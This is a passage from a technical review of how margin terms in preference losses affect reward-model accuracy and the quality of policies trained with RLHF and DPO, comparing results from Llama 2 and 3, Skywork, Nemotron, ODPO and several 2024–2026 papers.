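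Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed margins from the average reward gaps of ten models and report a clear gain from adding them when training on all of Anthropic's pairs. When they trained only on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, the improvement was minor. They attribute this to the large differences these pairs already have. It may also be because the margins in this group are all large, so a varying margin acts more like a fixed one and no longer shifts the emphasis of training from weak preferences to strong ones.

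This result is compatible with Llama 2's. Meta trained on preferences of every strength and found the largest gain when it tested the model on strong ones. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained only on strong preferences and found that soft labels helped more than the margin. The soft labels kept the training loss from falling to zero, and the researchers conclude that the model then learned more general features instead of surface patterns.

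Over a full training run, the models with and without a margin both overfitted, and their accuracy on the original validation labels fell after peaking at about 4,500 steps. Both did better on those labels than models trained after the researchers had corrected or softened suspicious labels, but their accuracy fluctuated strongly on two validation sets that GPT-4 had labeled or checked. Wang, Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were learning errors in the original labels. A small gain on such labels may therefore come partly from predicting annotators' mistakes. Computing the margins also took ten extra reward models, so a fair baseline would be a single model trained to imitate those ten models' average score.

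Fang and colleagues claim an even larger gain for ChARM, their reward model for role-playing chatbots, which ranked preferences 13% better than a no-margin model. ChARM started from fewer than 5,000 expert-labeled pairs for each of the two qualities it judges. One would expect a margin to help most when the dataset is small.

But besides the margin, ChARM adds a language-modeling loss and draws further pairs from a pool of 20,000 unlabeled samples. The researchers use an early version of the reward model to compute each new pair's reward gap, then add the pair's margin. They keep the pair if the total is high. If it is low, they have a response rewritten to make the preference clearer, for example by removing a character's gestures or making the worse answer less fluent. The 13% is for the combined method, and the extra data could account for much of it.

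### Llama 3 and the effect of more data

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives "diminishing improvements after data scaling" as Meta's reason for dropping the margin, but includes no accuracy figures there to support it. The phrase could mean that the benefit had disappeared or that it had become too small to justify the extra term.

As the dataset grows, a margin can add fewer accuracy points even if it still saves the same share of data. In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiment on ranking preferences by agreement, their method matched the no-margin loss with about 30% fewer pairs, which is roughly equivalent to half a doubling of the dataset. If doubling the data would raise accuracy by 2 points, such a method adds about 1 point. On a larger dataset, where doubling would add only 0.4 points, it adds about 0.2.

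With unlimited data and a network that could fit every pair, a reward model trained without a margin would always score the majority's choice higher, and no other loss could achieve higher accuracy on people's votes. Real training does not meet these conditions, so we cannot tell from this how large a dataset must be before a margin stops helping.

More data would not remove a margin's possible benefit for learning preference strength, because even many nearly unanimous votes give little information about strength. The Llama 3 result is therefore an argument against using margins to improve accuracy, but it does not show whether margins improve the sizes of the gaps between reward scores.

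Meta also filtered out pairs with similar responses for Llama 3, so the amount of data was not the only change from Llama 2. Llama 2's annotators would have given many such pairs the lowest grade, and therefore a margin of zero. Removing these pairs makes the remaining margins more alike, so varying the margin does less to distinguish between pairs.

Llama 3 also added a step for some prompts, in which annotators edited the chosen response to improve it further. This produced a ranking of three responses, with the edited one first and the rejected one last. Like InstructGPT's longer rankings, these rankings produce unequal reward gaps without strength labels, so they could have replaced part of what the margin had contributed.

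The other experiments do not show that the benefit steadily shrinks as data grows. HelpSteer2-Preference had only 6,766 training pairs, yet its margin improved the overall score by at most 0.3 points. Llama 2's margins helped by about half a point in a project that collected over 1.4 million comparisons. These experiments differ in their models, labels and tests, so comparing them can't settle whether more data removes the benefit. None of the experiments described here tested this directly by training with and without a margin on increasing shares of one dataset, several times at each size.

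### What developers use

The two leading open reward models of autumn 2024 were trained without a margin. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model used the no-margin loss and scored 93.8 on RewardBench. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' final model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, used strength weights and scored 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models on October 1, 2024. Part of that score came from extrapolation, which meant taking the change in the network's parameters during preference training and extending it further in the same direction.

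Such small differences at the top of RewardBench are weak evidence about the losses, partly because the benchmark's labels come from different sources. Skywork's model led the Nemotron model by at most 2.2 points on the parts of Chat-Hard labeled by humans, but by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the parts labeled by GPT-4, possibly because GPT-4 also labeled some of Skywork's training data.

The textbook by Lambert and the two 2026 papers cited earlier describe training without a margin as the usual practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also presents the no-margin loss first and calls a margin "a common extension", with the same m for every pair. Neither book reports how many developers use each loss, and a technique that is common in textbooks and software may not be common in the strongest models.

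Developers have had a practical reason to work on improving their training data instead of on margins. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.9 on RewardBench when trained on a widely used mix of 700,000 pairs, and 92.5 when trained on the team's own selection of 80,000 pairs. The 27-billion-parameter model rose from 93.8 to 96.8 after the team filtered the data further and replaced some pairs. The team did not release that version at first, because it could not tell whether the higher score reflected a better reward model or overfitting to the benchmark.

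## Whether the trained language model gets better

A reward model that ranks more pairs correctly does not always lead to a better policy. In the SimPO experiments, accuracy on unseen pairs kept rising as the margin grew, but the policy's responses got better and then worse. Whether a margin helps the policy depends on whether the training method uses the sizes of the reward gaps and whether the margin changes those sizes usefully.

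### When the size of a gap reaches the policy

In best-of-N selection, the developer keeps the highest-scoring of N responses to a prompt, so only the order of the scores matters.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the reference model does use the sizes of the reward gaps. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. If response A's reward exceeds response B's by Δ, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A rather than B by exp(Δ/β). Doubling every gap therefore has the same effect as halving β. If a margin only doubled all the gaps, the developer could cancel its effect by dividing all rewards by 2.

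A fixed margin also changes the ratios between reward gaps. With m = 1, the gap for a 95% majority grows from 2.94 to 3.90. The table shows the margin's remaining effect after the developer divides all rewards by 1.32, which returns that gap to 2.94. The odds assume β = 1 and a reference model equally likely to write either response.

| Votes for A | Gap, no margin | Gap, m = 1, rescaled | Policy's odds, no margin | Policy's odds, m = 1, rescaled |
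|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1.22 | 1.32 |
| 75 of 100 | 1.10 | 1.35 | 3.00 | 3.84 |
| 95 of 100 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 19 | 19 |

The gap for the weakest majority is still about 1.4 times too large. At β = 1 this hardly matters, because the policy writes A 57% of the time instead of 55%. But developers often use a much smaller β, and at β = 0.1 the same distortion raises the odds of A from 7.4 to 16.4.

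Rescaling also preserves the intended effect of a varying margin. In the earlier example, a margin of 3 raised the gap for a medical correction to 5.89, while the gap for a spelling correction stayed at 2.94. Halving all rewards reduces these gaps to 2.94 and 1.47. At β = 1, the odds are then 19 to 1 for the medical correction and 4.4 to 1 for the spelling correction. Without a margin, both would be 19 to 1.

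A different kind of rescaling can remove this distinction. Suppose the developer samples two responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each and divides by their standard deviation. The better response then gets 1 and the worse one gets −1 on every prompt, whether the gap was 5.89 or 2.94, so the rewards no longer reflect the medical prompt's greater importance.

Rescaling preserves the relative sizes of the reward differences within a prompt. Suppose one response gives the right dose, another gives the right dose with a misspelling, and a third gives the wrong dose with the same misspelling. If each fault lowers the reward by 2.94 points, the rescaled rewards are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the varying margin raises the penalty for the wrong dose to 5.89, they become 1.07, 0.27 and −1.34, so the response with only a misspelling moves closer to the faultless one. Wang, Bukharin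 and colleagues did not divide by the spread when they trained a policy with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They sampled four responses per prompt and subtracted from each reward only the average of the other three, which preserves differences between prompts in how widely the rewards are spread.

Developers can also change the gaps without a margin, through their choice of pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyze a common way to build a dataset, in which a judge picks the best of N responses as the chosen one. If the developer draws the rejected response independently and no single response is very probable, their formula for the no-margin loss gives a gap of

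(N − 1) · log(F_A / F_B),

where F_A is the share of the model's responses that are no better than A, and F_B is the same share for B. If these shares are 90% and 50%, the gap is 0.59 for N = 2 and 1.76 for N = 4. A larger N stretches all gaps by the same factor, which a larger β can offset. The gap depends on how many of the model's responses lie between A and B in quality. It does not depend on how much better A is, so a larger N cannot replace strength labels.

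### Gaps and the speed of learning

Training usually stops well short of the ideal policy. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used REINFORCE with β = 0.01. With that β, a reward gap of 1 between two responses would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring one by e^100 if training reached the ideal policy, but they kept the policy from step 95. In such a short run, reward gaps matter mainly because they affect how fast the policy learns.

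Take a policy that writes either A or B, and let q be its probability of writing A. If training adjusts the log odds of A, the slope of the expected reward, leaving out the penalty, is

q · (1 − q) · Δ.

The slope is small when the gap is small or when the policy almost always writes the same response. In both cases, the variance of the rewards of the policy's responses, q(1 − q)Δ², is low.

A reward model's pairwise accuracy does not measure whether the language model trained with it gets better. Suppose one reward model ranks the two responses correctly on every prompt, but with a reward gap of only 0.1. Another ranks them correctly on 90% of prompts, with a gap of 1 on every prompt, including those it gets wrong. If the language model starts at even odds and learns each prompt separately, the less accurate reward model at first raises the average probability of the better response eight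 times as fast. With enough training, the accurate reward model produces the better language model. Pukdee and colleagues study only the reward model, and cite Razin and colleagues on how properties of the reward relate to the language model's performance.

A margin could thus improve a short training run without making the reward model more accurate. But if it widens all reward gaps equally, a developer can get the same speed by raising the learning rate while keeping the ratio of rewards to β the same. A varying margin speeds up learning on some differences more than on others, which a single learning rate cannot do.

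### A direct comparison of three treatments

Chittepu and colleagues compared no margin, a fixed margin and a varying margin in the same experiment. They first trained Llama-3.2-3B on example responses from UltraFeedback. They then trained it with DPO for one pass through about 60,000 preference pairs, with β = 0.1, and repeated the training with six random seeds.

The fixed margin was 1. The score-based margin was the difference between the scores that language models gave the two responses in a pair. The researchers also tested strength weights and their own method, which learns margins from comparisons between preferences. They chose those comparisons either at random or so that each pair was the stronger one equally often.

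The table shows the correlation between each policy's implicit reward gaps and the score differences, and the policy's accuracy on test pairs. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model UltraRM scored the policy's response higher than the no-margin policy's response. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for length.

| Loss | Correlation | Accuracy | Win rate over no margin | AlpacaEval 2 |
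|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.294 | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 0.293 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Score-based margin | 0.343 | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Strength weights | 0.338 | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Compared preferences, random selection | 0.364 | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |
| Compared preferences, equal selection | 0.245 | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |

The score-based margin beat the fixed margin by 6.4 points in win rate, far more than the reported uncertainty of about 1 point. It also raised the correlation between the policy's reward gaps and the annotated strengths. The fixed margin left correlation and accuracy unchanged, but the policy trained with it won more often than the no-margin policy.

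AlpacaEval 2 gives weaker support. The fixed margin shows no benefit there, and the score-based margin's lead of 0.7 points is no larger than the uncertainty of either result. Only the method with randomly selected comparisons is clearly ahead. The three main treatments ranked in the same order for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with win rates of 55% for the fixed margin and 59% for the score-based one, but the researchers report no uncertainty for that model.

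### Better ranking and worse responses

Accuracy and writing quality diverged between the two ways of selecting comparisons. Equal selection raised accuracy to 80%, almost 9 points above the no-margin policy, but its win rate was 4.6 points below that of random selection. Chittepu and colleagues found that equal selection made the policy better at ranking weak preferences and worse at ranking strong ones. They suggest that the policy overfitted to noisy weak preferences. On RewardBench, it scored 69.8 on Reasoning, compared with 75.9 for the no-margin policy, but its Chat score rose by 12 points.

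They also offer a theoretical explanation, a bound on the error rate for new pairs. One term of the bound grows with the square root of

Σ 1/m_i²,

where m_i is the margin of training pair i. A pair with a margin of 0.1 adds 100 times as much to this sum as a pair with a margin of 1, so a dataset with many weak preferences has a looser bound. The effect should be largest on test data that differ from the training data, which would explain why equal selection did well on UltraFeedback's own test pairs and poorly elsewhere.

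The bound does not imply that developers should use large margins, because its first term, the average margin loss divided by log 2, rises with the margins. If every reward gap equals its margin, this term alone is 1, which is useless as a bound because an error rate can never exceed 1. The bound is informative only when the gaps clearly exceed the margins. Chittepu and colleagues prove it for rewards that are weighted sums of features and present it as intuition for neural networks.

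### What could explain the gains

Random selection changes both the margins and which pairs the policy trains on. Because the policy trains only on the stronger pair in each comparison, the strongest quarter of the preferences supplies about 44% of the training examples and the weakest quarter about 6%. The experiment did not include a version that selected pairs in the same way but used no margin, so it does not show how much the margin adds.

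Random selection also gave the policy twice as many training examples. To check whether this explained its lead, the researchers trained the policy for a second pass with each of the other methods.

| Loss | Win rate after one pass | Win rate after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin of 1 | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| Score-based margin | 61.3% | 56.1% |
| Strength weights | 53.7% | 59.5% |

None of them reached the 62.4% of random selection, and Chittepu and colleagues conclude that random selection's advantage did not come from longer training. But the order of the other three reversed. After two passes, the fixed margin did slightly better than the score-based one, so the case for varying margins in this experiment depends on when training stops. Accuracy fell in the second pass for all of these losses and for the no-margin loss.

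A smaller test gives more reason to think that longer training explains part of the gain. With 7,500 preference pairs, the score-based margin had a win rate of 60% and the fixed margin 56%. The method with randomly selected comparisons reached 57% when it used as many comparisons as there were pairs, so it did not beat the score-based margin with equal numbers of training examples. It reached 71% with twice as many comparisons and 77% with four times as many, but the researchers did not give the other methods extra passes in this test. The earlier finding that almost random comparison labels did no harm also suggests that something other than preference strength produced part of the gain.

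The fixed margin was also at a disadvantage because the researchers tried only one value. A score-based margin can be much larger than 1, so it may have performed better because its margins were larger on average rather than because they varied. Comparing it with a fixed margin equal to that average would separate the two explanations. The researchers also used the same learning rate for the DPO variants, although a margin increases the gradients.

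UltraRM's training data came from the same source as the policies' data, so its scores are not an independent measure of them. It also did not correct for length. On AlpacaEval 2, responses from the policy with score-based margins averaged 1,915 characters, compared with 1,800 for the no-margin policy. For a question about street food in Austin, UltraRM scored a list of ten vendors from the policy trained with random selection at 5.69, and a list of five from the policy with score-based margins at −0.09. A reward model like UltraRM does not check whether the vendors exist, so a longer list can score higher even if some entries are invented.

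### Five thousand pairs

Chittepu and colleagues also ran the comparison with 5,000 pairs, this time with GPT-4.1-mini judging which of two preferences was stronger.

| Loss | Correlation | Accuracy | Win rate over no margin | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.117 | 62.8% | – | 7.7% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 0.104 | 61.5% | 53.1% | 8.4% |
| Score-based margin | 0.105 | 61.3% | 56.9% | 10.4% |
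| Strength weights | 0.151 | 64.0% | 50.7% | 8.1% |
| Compared preferences, random selection | 0.141 | 63.0% | 62.2% | 11.1% |

The score-based margin lowered the correlation and the accuracy but improved the responses, according to both judges. Strength weights did best on correlation and accuracy but hardly improved the responses. In this run, more accurate learning of preference strengths, at least as the correlation measures it, therefore cannot explain why the policy with score-based margins wrote better responses.

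The drop in correlation may be specific to this run. With 7,500 pairs, the same kind of margin raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.186. The number of pairs differs by only half, so the effect of margins on learned strength seems unstable when data are scarce.

### DPO with human strength labels

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used grades from people instead of language models, and trained three policies from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with DPO. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo scores answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10.

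| Policy | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 8.22 | 38.1% | 55.7% |
| No margin | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Varying margin | 8.58 | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| Strength weights | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9% |

The three policies score about the same. On Arena-Hard they differ by at most 0.3 points, while the 95% confidence intervals extend about 2.7 points either way. On AlpacaEval 2 they differ by 0.7 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1.7. These differences are too small to support the researchers' conclusion that strength weights work best and that this shows the importance of modeling preference strength. All three policies also scored lower on Arena-Hard than the model they started from.

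The choice of β may have limited the margin's effect. The researchers tried β = 0.01 and β = 0.001 for each loss and chose the smaller value for the varying margin. At β = 0.001, the policy reaches a gap of 3 only if its log-probability ratios for the two responses differ by 3,000. If they differ by 100, the gap Δ is 0.1, and the push is 0.71 for a margin of 1 and 0.95 for a margin of 3. Because the gap stays far below the margin, the margin works like a mild strength weight. It gives a "much better" pair about 1.3 times the push of a "slightly better" one, compared with three times for the actual strength weights.

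The training algorithm made a much larger difference. The researchers trained the same starting model with two reinforcement learning algorithms, both times using a reward model they had trained with strength weights. The model scored 58.6% on Arena-Hard with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is widely used, and 85.0% with REINFORCE. The researchers did not train policies on their no-margin or varying-margin reward models, so these results do not show whether a margin helps in reinforcement learning.

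### Reward at an equal distance from the reference model

A comparison at a single value of β can be misleading, because a loss that widens the gaps may simply move the policy further from its reference model. Amini and colleagues therefore trained many policies with DPO and with ODPO, their version of DPO with a varying margin, and measured the average reward of each policy's responses and its KL divergence from the reference model. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy has a higher reward without a larger divergence.

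"Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset" tests ODPO on GPT-2 Large, trained to write positive movie reviews. The paper compares policies by their reward and their KL divergence from the starting model, and counts how many on the Pareto front came from each method. ODPO produced all of the policies on the front with 5,000 and 10,000 preference pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500. When a model was trained to avoid toxic text, ODPO produced all of them with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs, and 57% with 10,000.

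These results are better evidence for a varying margin than a higher reward alone would be, because moving further from the reference model would not by itself put a policy on the front. The shares do not show how far ahead ODPO was, since even a tiny advantage can put a policy on the front. In the movie-review test, the classifier that set the margins also scored the results. The margins in that test mostly reduced training on nearly equal pairs, so the test is better evidence about playing down weak preferences than about emphasizing strong ones.

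For summaries, Amini and colleagues took the margins from human quality ratings. ODPO's summaries beat human-written ones more often than DPO's did, on average across several settings for the randomness of the output.

### Policies guided by a separate reward model

The experiments described so far applied the margin directly to the policy. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used it in reward models and then trained policies on the scores with PPO. They compared an ordinary reward model with four others. The first used only a margin, taken from the average score gaps of ten earlier models, and the second used only corrected labels. The third combined the margin with corrected labels, and the fourth combined it with softened labels.

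One experiment omitted the KL penalty to show how each reward model affected training. Late in training, the policies guided by the ordinary reward model and by the one with only a margin moved away from the reference model rapidly and erratically, so the margin alone did not stabilize training. When the reward model used corrected or softened labels, the divergence grew steadily.

GPT-4 Turbo nevertheless judged all four methods, including the margin alone, to be clearly better than the ordinary reward model on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The improvement was smaller on 100 ordinary requests for help. Wang, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the preference data for harmful prompts contained more errors, which would make removing noise more useful for those prompts. Their margin also weakens the effect of labels that look wrong, so the gain may come from that rather than from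 wider gaps for strong preferences.

Qin and colleagues tested their margin, the average gap in each batch, with best-of-N selection instead of PPO because PPO can be unstable. Their reward models had between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters and chose among up to 256 responses. GPT-4 and a larger reward model judged the selected responses on 500 prompts. With every reward model, the selected responses won more than half of their comparisons. For the smaller of two policies, the win rate peaked at 64 responses with the smallest reward model and at 8 with the largest.

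The paper does not specify the baseline in these comparisons. If it was a no-margin reward model choosing from the same responses, the margin improved the selection. If it was a single unselected response, a no-margin reward model would probably have beaten it too. In either case, the test depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether the margin made the sizes of the gaps between scores more useful for training a policy.
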